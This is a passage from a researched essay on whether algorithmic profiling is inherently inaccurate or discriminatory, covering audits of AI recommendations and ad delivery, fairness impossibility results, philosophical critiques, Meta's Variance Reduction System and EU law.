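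*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found that the job lists models produced for men and women had few titles in common. But one model's lists varied about as much when the researchers repeated the same prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, two answers to the same prompt scored 0.517, and a man's and a woman's lists scored 0.527. Without this check, the researchers might have mistaken randomness for sexism. The check covered only eight résumés, so it could have missed a small effect.

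Studies of how AI models recommend doctors seem to contradict each other. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), models choosing between invented profiles favoured Hispanic, South Asian and Black women over white men by 3.9 to 5.7 percentage points. Ratings had a much larger effect, with 4.7 stars instead of 3.9 raising a doctor's chances of being chosen by 31 points. But *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) cites an audit of 40,500 requests for real orthopaedic surgeons, in which the valid recommendations skewed male and white.

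Both results could be right. A model comparing two profiles is given the relevant facts, but when a model is asked to name a surgeon without them, its answer depends on who appears often in its training data. Some of the skew may also reflect the profession, since most American orthopaedic surgeons are men. For patients, the more urgent problem is that fewer than half of the recommendations in that audit were valid surgeons.

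Small businesses can be missing in the same way. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) reports that four AI assistants, in 2,208 answers, never mentioned 86 percent of the 4,776 venues in a census. Having a website and many reviews predicted whether an assistant would name a venue, but quality did not. The assistants also recommended 93 venues that had permanently closed.

### Feeling misread, and feeling hidden

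Some users object to how a feed portrays them. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) argues that TikTok gives Latine users in the United States (people of Latin American descent) a space for their identity but also narrows that identity. Tests of accuracy can miss this complaint, because a user may watch every video to the end and still find that the videos together present a stereotype.

Users can also find it hard to correct the feed. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites reports that pressing TikTok's "Not Interested" button does not stop similar videos from appearing. In the EU, users of the largest platforms can instead choose a feed that is not based on profiling.

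A lack of complaints does not show that a recommendation system serves everyone equally well. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) found that Italian listeners had little awareness that women might be under-represented in their music recommendations. Each listener sees only their own recommendations and has no others to compare them with.

Creators can see their view counts, and many believe that platforms hide their work because of who they are. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) analysed ten videos in which creators expressed frustration with the algorithm, which is enough to understand the complaint but not to establish how common it is. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) found that marginalised creators did not always report more censorship than others, but they were more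 likely to report it for content that seemed to follow the rules.

In 2025 women on LinkedIn tried to test whether the platform showed men's posts to more people than women's. According to The Independent, two women with a combined following of more than 154,000 asked two men with about 9,400 followers between them to post the same content at the same time, and the men's posts reached more people. Other women changed their profiles. Hinchliffe (2025) reports in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* that one woman's views rose by 818 percent after she took a man's name for a day, and another's reach rose by 220 percent after she changed her gender setting. A third woman's visibility fell, and she believed this was because LinkedIn now treated her as a Black man.

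LinkedIn replied that it does not use gender, race or age to rank posts, but does use signals such as a member's position, industry and network. As Hinchliffe points out, those signals would favour men if men hold better positions. That would not explain a gain from changing only the gender setting, but the women's experiments cannot show that the setting caused their gains. View counts vary greatly from post to post, and people with dramatic results are the most likely to publish them. One woman who reported a 400 percent rise had also rewritten her posts in more "agentic", stereotypically male language, according to Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn see engagement spike after switching profiles to 'male'*. A better test would switch the setting at random over many weeks and change nothing else.

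Even a very large data set can lead to the wrong conclusion. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour in April 2026 to see whether TikTok was hiding one side of an argument. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, they found a gap in reach that was very unlikely to be due to chance. But a hundred readings of one video provide little more information than one reading. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. The side that had looked suppressed had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

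Ibrahim and Girmay tested political stance rather than race or gender, and their method could have missed a small effect or the demotion of individual videos. Their result therefore does not refute Black creators' complaints, but it shows why a low view count cannot prove them.

Comparing identical posts rules out more alternative explanations. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) does this for custom feeds on the social network Bluesky, using 64,853 sets of posts with the same text. A post's rank was related to whether its author was new to the feed. The same method could test for differences by race or gender if researchers had reliable demographic data on the people posting.

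## Are error and discrimination inherent in profiling?

Measured faults vary greatly between systems. Google's gender labels were far more accurate than data brokers', and LinkedIn's delivery of job advertisements showed no detectable skew in a test that found skew on Facebook. To show that such faults are inherent, critics need a reason why any profiling system would have them, and statisticians and philosophers have proposed several.

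### People with identical data

A profiling system cannot distinguish between two people if it has the same data about both, however different they are. Suppose that 100 users have identical records and that 30 of them will buy a tent this summer. If the system must predict yes or no, the most accurate prediction is that nobody will buy one, which is wrong for 30 people. Better software cannot reduce that number with the same records. The model of prediction in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) includes this limit.

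More data can reduce the minimum error. If 40 of the 100 users have searched for campsites, and 27 of those 40 will buy a tent, the system can predict that all 40 will buy and the other 60 will not. It then makes 16 mistakes: 13 searchers who buy nothing and three buyers who never searched. The minimum error therefore depends on what data the company has collected, and lowering it reduces users' privacy somewhat. A little error will probably remain whatever data the company collects, because some people have not yet decided whether to buy.

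So some error is inherent in predicting what people will do. The argument is weaker for facts that people could state themselves, such as their age. It also applies less to probabilities than to yes-or-no labels. If a system gives each of the 100 users a 30 percent chance of buying a tent, none of its predictions is false. The brokers' gender labels were so much worse than Google's that most of their errors must have been avoidable. The argument also doesn't imply that errors fall on one group more than another. That happens when a company has poorer data on one group, as brokers do on people with low incomes.

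### Why fairness measures conflict

A company that can't avoid errors usually can't spread them evenly across groups by every measure at once either. The proof came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found that in Florida the score produced false alarms more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a "high risk" label was equally reliable for both races, because about the same share of the people who received it went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true at the same time.

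Her result uses the group's base rate (p), the label's precision, also called its positive predictive value (PPV), and two error rates. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the trait whom it labels.

In a group of N people, pN have the trait and the system correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct labels there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong labels is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the trait gives

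FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a system has the same precision and false negative rate for two groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right side of the equation. Groups with different base rates must then have different false positive rates, unless the system makes no false positives or correctly flags nobody.

Suppose an app flags users it believes to be under 18, and that one ethnic group among its users is much younger than another.

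| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Minors (base rate) | 1,000 (50%) | 400 (20%) |
| Minors flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Adults flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Flagged users are equally likely to be minors in both groups, and the app finds the same share of minors in each. Yet an adult in the younger group is four times as likely to have to prove her age. The company could lower her group's false positive rate to 4.4 percent while keeping precision at 80 percent, but only by missing 82.5 percent of the group's minors. If it lowered the rate while still finding 70 percent of them, precision would rise to 94 percent, and a flag would be more reliable for the younger group than for the other.

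In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The tool also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which raises their false positive rate further.

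Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for systems that assign each person a probability of having a trait. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent have the trait. The average score of people with the trait should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people without it.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the trait and x the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the trait, so (1 − p)x + py = p, where p is the group's base rate. This rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If one group has a base rate of 0.5, then x = 1 − y, and if another has a base rate of 0.2, then 4x = 1 − y. Both equations hold only if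 x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the groups to have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting the conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal.

Their examples include advertising. If fewer women than men want to see football advertisements, and the platform's forecasts are calibrated for both sexes but imperfect, then it must give women lower average scores than men, either among people who want the advertisements or among people who don't. Lower scores for women who want them would mean that a woman who loves football sees fewer than an equally keen man, while lower scores for women who don't want them would do no harm.

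The theorem covers every method of scoring people, including a panel of human judges, so this conflict is inherent. But the conflict is between measures, and a method that fails one of them wrongs people only if they were owed equality by that measure. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The effect of a false positive also depends on what the label leads to. If it brings extra help, the person may benefit. She shows that if it brings a longer sentence, the average gap in punishment between the two groups' non-reoffenders equals the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the app's gap of 13 percentage points and an extra year in prison, the average gap in punishment would be nearly seven weeks per person.

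Even under the theorem, some systems are better than others. If the app raised its precision to 95 percent and missed 10 percent of minors, the false positive rates would be 4.7 percent in the younger group and 1.2 percent in the older one. Adults in the younger group would still be four times as likely to face a wrongful age check, but far fewer people in either group would face one.

### If race and sex are not traits

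Comparing error rates takes the groups for granted. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object that researchers treat race and sex as traits of an individual, like shoe size, when social relations make these categories what they are. They draw an analogy with religion. Attending Mass and believing in the Pope's infallibility are part of what being Catholic is, rather than causes or effects of it. If a statistician held them constant to estimate how being Catholic affects some outcome, it is unclear what would be left to measure.

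Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women, but within departments women did about as well as men, or slightly better. The overall gap arose because more women applied to competitive departments, so on one common reading, sex had no direct effect. They reply that in a society that regards mathematics as a male subject, the choice of department is part of what it means to be a man or a woman, so adjusting for it removes part of what is being studied.

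A platform that says it looks only at interests, not sex, relies on the same doubtful separation. But this argument concerns how to recognise discrimination, and it does not show that all profiling discriminates. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want people to work out what a social category consists of and then debate which practices wrong its members, a debate that would be pointless if every practice did.

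Some philosophers think that race can be a cause in the ordinary sense even if it is socially constructed. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Red is a more general description of the same fact. Race can likewise be a general description of many social facts, as long as researchers state which facts they count as part of it.

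Whether a comparison holds other attributes equal can change its finding. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. It found no such preference when the candidates' other attributes were held equal, but did find one when those attributes varied with ethnicity, as they do in society.

Audits of platforms also have to choose whether to hold behaviour equal between groups. The TikTok study varied only whether accounts had men's or women's names, using identical scrolling routines, and found no significant difference by gender. In the YouTube study, accounts watched videos that men or women more often watch, and the political recommendations they received diverged. The studies addressed different questions on different platforms, so their results don't contradict each other. Anyone who reports that a platform does or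 does not discriminate has to justify the choice of comparison as well as the measurement.

### Labels that change people

People may also change in response to how others classify them. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the "looping effect" in his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006). Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. The first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had added the new behaviour to the standard symptoms. They also taught that childhood abuse caused the disorder, and patients then retrieved memories of abuse. Hacking concludes that by 1985 multiple personality had become a way to be a person, though it had not been one in 1955. He calls the people experts study "moving targets" because studying them changes them.

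If users change in response to being profiled, a profile may be out of date as soon as a platform acts on it. But this looping normally requires people to know about the label. *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* explains that people change their behaviour because they can learn of a classification and understand it. A patient hears her diagnosis from a doctor, belongs to a patients' group and watches talk shows about her condition, but a user whom an advertising system has labelled a "frequent traveller" usually doesn't find out.

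Looping is more likely where users guess how a platform classifies them. The women who changed their LinkedIn profiles to male were reacting to a classification they believed was hurting them, and Hacking counts this kind of resistance among the forces that reshape categories. Hidden labels can also affect people by changing what they see. Hacking mentions a rival view that treatments, not ideas, change people, and showing someone fitness videos every day is more like a treatment than a diagnosis.

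None of this makes profiles inherently inaccurate. Users' reactions can make a feed's predictions more accurate, as when a user comes to like what it shows her, or less accurate, as when she resists it. Tsou (2007) also gives reasons to doubt that classified people are moving targets. People with schizophrenia or depression know how doctors classify them, but Tsou argues that a biological regularity still identifies them. Many traits that platforms infer also stay the same however people are classified. An app that puts a user in the wrong age band, for example, does not change her age. When people do change, a platform that recomputes its profiles every day can follow them more closely than a diagnostic manual can.

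### "Don't judge me by my group"

Perhaps profiling wrongs people even when its predictions are good. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes an employer who might reject a well-qualified young woman because other women leave work to raise children, though she has never considered doing so. She asks the employer not to judge her by her group. If everyone has a right not to be judged this way, profiling is inherently wrong, because it always judges a person by what is true of others.

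The difficulty with this critique is that people judge one another by generalisations all the time. *Differences That Make a Difference* calls profiling a universal feature of human cognition, whether it takes the form of a stereotype, a statistic or an algorithm. Even a good reference from a former boss is useful only because people who did well in one job tend to do well in the next. If people had a right not to be judged by any generalisation, employers would have almost no basis for choosing between applicants.

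Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower right. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, discuss an invented admissions officer, Parker, who discards Muhammad's application because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Parker fails this test because he ignores the rest of the CV. A platform with thousands of facts about each user might pass it, and would do better than an advertiser who buys space in a magazine knowing only that most of its readers are men. But it would be odd if a company showed people more respect by watching them more closely.

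Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has described careful use of evidence but missed what is special about respecting a person. In the Yale Law Journal, Eidelson (2020) separates two meanings of "treating people as individuals". In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, which one can also do for dogs by testing each animal instead of banning certain breeds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the testing is and how harmful mistakes would be. In the thick sense, it means respecting someone's individuality. Eidelson (2013) argues in *Treating People as Individuals* that this does not require giving up generalisation. In his view, Parker is at fault for treating a group statistic as settling how Muhammad will behave, when that is up to Muhammad.

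Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is quite the right idea, because wrongfully locking someone up violates her autonomy without denying that she is an individual. They think people should pay attention to one another's agency, meaning what each person believes, wants and intends. They add that people sometimes act as members of a group and deserve recognition for that too.

Either account would condemn some profiling and allow the rest. A feed that predicts what a user will watch from her past choices takes those choices into account, though it also uses other people's. An auction that withholds a job advertisement from a woman because women seldom click on such advertisements treats her as if she had already made a choice that she has not made.

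Ordinary generalisations can also harm people the law does not protect. In *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, Scholes (2014) imagines an employer who has twelve good candidates for five interviews and drops the two smokers after reading that smokers are less productive on average. Scholes argues that this can degrade applicants and limit their freedom, even though the employer has nothing against smokers and breaks no law.

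In another of her examples, an employer sorts applications by college and rejects everyone from unfamiliar foreign colleges. Even if the employer doesn't think their graduates are worse, knowing less about them makes hiring them a risk. People with little data in their digital profiles could lose out in the same way, and competition may not help them. Scholes reports that economists expected competition to hurt employers who discriminate out of prejudice, but found that discriminating on statistics can be profitable. A company that profiles people for profit therefore has a lasting reason to discriminate in this way. This does not show that profiling must discriminate, but it may matter as much in practice.

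### Compared with whom?

Human decision-makers generalise and make mistakes too, so a fault in profiling is a reason to stop only if the alternative is better. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager may not know why she rejected someone, or may not say. Investigators can check what outcome an algorithm predicts and which data it learned from, then change one input and run it again. Researchers worked in much the same way when they traced the hospital software's bias to its use of spending. But investigators can do this only if the law or the company gives them access, which outsiders who study ad delivery seldom have.

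In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reviews some of the best-known evidence comparing human and algorithmic decisions, which comes from American bail hearings. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent without raising crime, and could narrow racial disparities at the same time. In practice, judges don't simply follow a score. In another study, 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that it lacked. In Kentucky, risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties responded by releasing more people. Within each county, Black and white defendants benefited about equally.

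Outperforming the average judge may also be too weak a standard. Narayanan describes a survey that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Their answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed that much risk.

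For platforms, comparing profiling with human judgement is often irrelevant, because no official used to decide which adults saw which job advertisement. The usual alternatives are to show an advertisement to everyone eligible in random order or to sort a feed by date, and neither requires a guess about anybody. The argument that people are biased too is therefore a poor defence of a skewed advertising auction. It is a better defence of software that ranks job candidates, because a recruiter would otherwise rank them.

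### What fairness measures leave out

Narayanan also thinks that statistical fairness is too narrow a stand-in for justice, an objection that applies to platforms' critics as well as their defenders. Error rates have little to do with whether it is just to jail people for crimes they have not committed and might never commit, using a score they can hardly understand or challenge. Courts would still have been doing this if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS.

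His clearest example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers test whether the products can predict who will do a job well. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored people at random would pass many bias tests, because its errors would fall equally on every group, but applicants would still have to perform for a machine to get a job. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and measuring the fairness of one system at a time does not reveal this pattern.

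In other cases the numbers are clear and the dispute is political. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an area the service covered. Narayanan considers this unjust because it prolongs the effects of segregation. But he thinks the public, rather than scholars applying a formula, should decide how much of that history a retailer has to make up for.

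This weakens both the claim that profiling is inherently discriminatory and the claim that it is easy to fix. If passing a fairness test doesn't make a system just, then the impossibility of passing every test doesn't make it unjust. Narayanan acknowledges that companies and police forces have sometimes changed or abandoned discriminatory systems, usually under public pressure. He finds few such successes, and blames the failures on broken institutions, the lack of a right to appeal and unresolved political disagreement. These causes lie mostly outside the software and vary from place to place.

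### Can a profile be both inaccurate and discriminatory?

The charges that profiling is inaccurate and that it is discriminatory seem to conflict. An advertiser will struggle to discriminate by ethnicity if most of the platform's guesses about it are wrong.

Suppose a landlord hides an advertisement for a flat from every user a platform has labelled as belonging to an ethnic minority. Of the platform's 1,000 users, 200 belong to the minority, and the platform gives 200 users the label.

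| Quality of the labels | Precision | Minority users excluded | Other users excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Mediocre | 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Good | 90% | 180 of 200 (90%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |

The landlord's intentions are just as bad with random labels, but minority users are then no more likely than others to miss the advertisement. With good labels, almost all of them miss it. The middle row shows profiling that is both inaccurate and discriminatory: two in five labels are wrong, and minority users are six times as likely as others to miss the advertisement. The 80 users who are wrongly labelled also miss it, because of a trait they don't have. A label is inaccurate if its precision is below 100 percent, and it can discriminate if its lift is above 1, so many labels can be both inaccurate and discriminatory.

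Better profiling would help this landlord to discriminate. It can also expose people, since a more accurate list of gay users is more dangerous in the hands of a hostile government. But greater accuracy can reduce discrimination when, for example, a hospital wants to advertise jobs to nurses. Suppose the platform correctly identifies 80 of 100 nurses in the majority and only 50 of 100 in the minority, because it has less data on minority users. These unequal errors keep more minority nurses from seeing the jobs, and finding the missing nurses would close the gap. Greater accuracy does not help in cases like the hospital software that predicted spending, because the spending itself reflects unequal treatment.

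A minority nurse might therefore want the hospital to identify her as a nurse but not want the landlord to identify her ethnicity. She can't easily have both if the two advertisers use the same platform, because the data that reveal her job may also reveal her ethnicity.

Checking for discrimination raises the same problem. It usually requires data on people's race, and Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that such records can themselves become a basis for discrimination or, at worst, state violence. Asking people directly probably gives the most accurate answers, but many will refuse. Inferring race from other data covers far more people but makes more errors, so the company would be checking for bias with a profile that is itself partly wrong.

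## Can profiling be repaired by design or by law?

The simplest way to stop a system from discriminating by race or sex seems to be to remove race and sex from it. In March 2019 Facebook agreed to try this for housing, job and credit advertisements, to settle lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), housing advertisers lost every targeting option whose name described or seemed associated with a protected group. Facebook also stopped using traits such as age and gender in its lookalike tool, which finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

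Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested both versions by uploading lists of people deliberately skewed by gender, age, race or politics. Even the new tool returned audiences skewed in the same way. As in the loan example, other data presumably stood in for the deleted traits. If an employer's staff are mostly men, a tool that looks for people who behave like them will still find mostly men. Imana and colleagues take the audit as evidence that a platform can carry out a settlement without delivering advertisements fairly.

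### Adjusting the auction

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 over both the targeting and the delivery of housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed, according to Reuters (2022). It also agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). VRS takes the opposite approach to the 2019 settlement by measuring race and sex to balance them.

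VRS starts with the users an advertiser has made eligible to see an advertisement and adds up every advertisement those users saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's share of that total is its eligible ratio. Its share of the views of this particular advertisement is its delivery ratio. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two, ignoring minus signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

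Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men get 0.4 of the views and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men for the ratios to match.

VRS shifts views by changing the bid that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. In the earlier auction example, Ruth did not see a job advertisement because its total value for her was 0.20 and a rival's was 0.22. If too few of the views have gone to women, VRS might raise the bid for her from 10 to 12. The total value then becomes 12 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.23, which is higher than the rival's, so she sees the job advertisement.

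The model that makes this adjustment receives a row of numbers summarising Ruth, along with the latest variance, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. It does not receive her race or sex, but the method presumably works because such numbers can encode both.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing advertisements had to have a low variance.

| Variance | Advertisements with at least 300 views | Advertisements with at least 1,000 views |
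|---|---|---|
| Gender, within 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, within 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An advertisement can meet a 10 percent variance limit without reaching anyone in a small group. Suppose an eligible audience is 70 percent white, 15 percent Hispanic, 10 percent Black and 5 percent other. If an advertisement reaches no Black users and white users get 70 percent of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which is within the limit.

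VRS also checks race and gender separately. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that this misses discrimination against people who belong to two groups. If an advertisement went only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, it could have no variance by race or by gender even though no Black woman saw it. Ebadolahi adds that VRS leaves out disability and national origin, and does not cover education or health care.

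### What VRS achieved, and at what cost

To test VRS, Imana and colleagues used six advertisements that were not for housing, including one for a hair product and one for golf. They ran each advertisement once normally and once with a false "housing" label, which switches VRS on. They repeated this with different audiences, which gave them 18 pairs to compare by race and 18 by gender.

Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Gender needed less correction, since the variance was already below 5 percent in 15 pairs without VRS. These figures somewhat overstate how well VRS worked. Outsiders cannot see the true eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of the VRS-adjusted advertisements, which made those advertisements likely to look close to the target. But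 VRS did change who saw the advertisements. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the hair product's audience without VRS and about 43 to 44 percent with it.

Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, where it seems weaker. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit offer, 55 to 60 percent of its audience was still Black. The test covered only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta did more where a court could enforce a target.

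Under VRS, advertisers also paid an average of 12 percent more to reach each person, and the same budget reached almost 10 percent fewer people. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

Some of these weaknesses come from the settlement's wording. It measures views instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives a small advertisement as much weight as a huge one. Using a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues estimated that if a platform exempted the largest 19 percent, as the race target would allow, 79 percent of all views would go uncorrected. They do not show that Meta did this.

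Guidehouse, the outside consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance, worked from totals that Meta supplied. It had no access to disaggregated data and created a synthetic dataset to supplement its analysis. Imana and colleagues report that Guidehouse also received no information on costs.

The extra cost of VRS was avoidable. The researchers divided a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. This reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Most advertisers could not run such campaigns themselves, because they do not know users' race and Meta does not let them target housing advertisements by sex. Meta could run them for advertisers, using the estimates it already makes for VRS.

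Meta was only temporarily obliged to run VRS. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that the settlement would end on 27 June 2026, and there is no public sign of an extension. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay a reviewer. It may still be running VRS by choice, but the job and credit results give reason to doubt that a voluntary version would be as strict.

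### Measuring race without knowing it

VRS takes users' sex from their profiles, but it has to estimate their race. Meta uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two clues:

P(race, given surname and postcode) ∝ P(race, given surname) × P(postcode, given race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a certain postcode is home to one in 100,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 100,000 of its white residents. For someone with that surname and postcode, the weights are 0.5 × 1 for Black and 0.5 × 4 for white, which gives a 20 percent chance of being Black. A Black woman with that surname and postcode therefore counts as one-fifth of a Black user.

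Such estimates can be correct in total even when they are wrong about individuals. If 100 people share a surname and postcode and 20 of them are Black, the estimates add up to the correct number. But if an advertisement reaches only those 20 Black residents, the method will estimate that a fifth of the audience was Black when everyone was. It can detect a skew only if the skew follows surnames and postcodes, so VRS may look more successful than it is. Imana and colleagues regard the effect of these estimates on VRS as an open question.

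Companies could ask users their race instead, but their lawyers tend to advise against it, according to *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI. Privacy law restricts the collection of such data, and a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to correct it may have created evidence against itself. The Partnership shares Narayanan's concern that measuring bias can distract from whether anyone should use a system at all.

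Gender data have gaps too. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) points out that users whose gender Google labels "unknown" are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Advertisers who balance a campaign by targeting men and women separately will leave all of them out. VRS also drops every view by users of unknown gender when it calculates variance by gender, so the repair still has the residual category that worried Bowker and Star.

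Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that was using Google Search ads to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but in its campaign to win as many clicks as possible, men accounted for 55.0 percent of views by users of known gender. Because Google does not let advertisers target users of "unknown" gender alone, the researchers paired a campaign for women with one for men and unknown users, then swapped the groups, alternating between the two arrangements for six weeks.

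| Campaign to win clicks | Men's share of spending | Men's share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Original, everyone eligible | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Men and women separately, unknown users excluded | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| Men and women separately, unknown users included | 53.2% | 54.7% |

Corpus and Koenecke call the inclusive version a useful middle ground because it cost less than excluding unknown users. But it barely changed who saw the advertisements, and the drop from 55.0 to 54.7 percent could easily be chance. Even the stricter version did not reach equality, because views by women cost more, so equal spending bought fewer of them. Splitting a budget may be cheaper than VRS, but both versions cost more than the original campaign.

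### What European law covers

The EU regulates profiling itself as well as its discriminatory effects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a specific law authorizes it, or it is necessary for a contract with that person.

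Most advertising probably falls outside this rule. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, typical targeted advertisements are too minor to count, but denying someone a job opportunity is significant. Withholding a job advertisement falls somewhere between the two. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, which made it harder for companies to say that someone else took the final decision.

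The GDPR also gives extra protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. In 2022 the court held that this includes data, such as a spouse's name, from which someone could infer one of these traits. A year later, in a case about Facebook, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A platform that wrongly labels a man as gay therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the label is false.

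The Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further for advertising. Article 26 bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with these sensitive data, and Article 28 bans all advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. But the GDPR's list of sensitive data does not include sex or age, so an algorithm that shows mechanics' jobs mainly to men does not break the Article 26 ban. This is why the Dutch complaint against Meta relied on equality law.

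In the TikTok audit by Solarova and colleagues, the ban on profiling minors seemed to work for paid advertisements but missed promotional videos. More than half of the advertising in the audit, for adults and minors together, was unlabelled promotional content. Article 26 requires TikTok to give creators a way to label such videos but not to check whether they use it. Creators had labelled between 2 and 11 percent of the promotional videos shown to the three minors' accounts. The researchers' software classified advertisements correctly about nine times in ten using what any viewer could see, so TikTok could probably find most unlabelled ones if the law required it to.

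The DSA also relies on disclosure. Platforms must tell users the main reasons they are seeing an advertisement, and the largest ones must keep a public archive of advertisements. Benzaamia and colleagues found that YouTube's explanations were mostly generic and left out some of the criteria the researchers had used as advertisers. Google's archive lacked 46.5 percent of the targeting attributes that users saw in their explanations, and X's lacked 28.9 percent.

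In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate decisions. It also proposed letting companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems. That change would ease the measurement problem, but it would also give companies another reason to hold records that can do harm if they leak. The Commission consulted separately in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which could cover influencer marketing, including the videos that the DSA misses.

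### The American retreat from disparate impact

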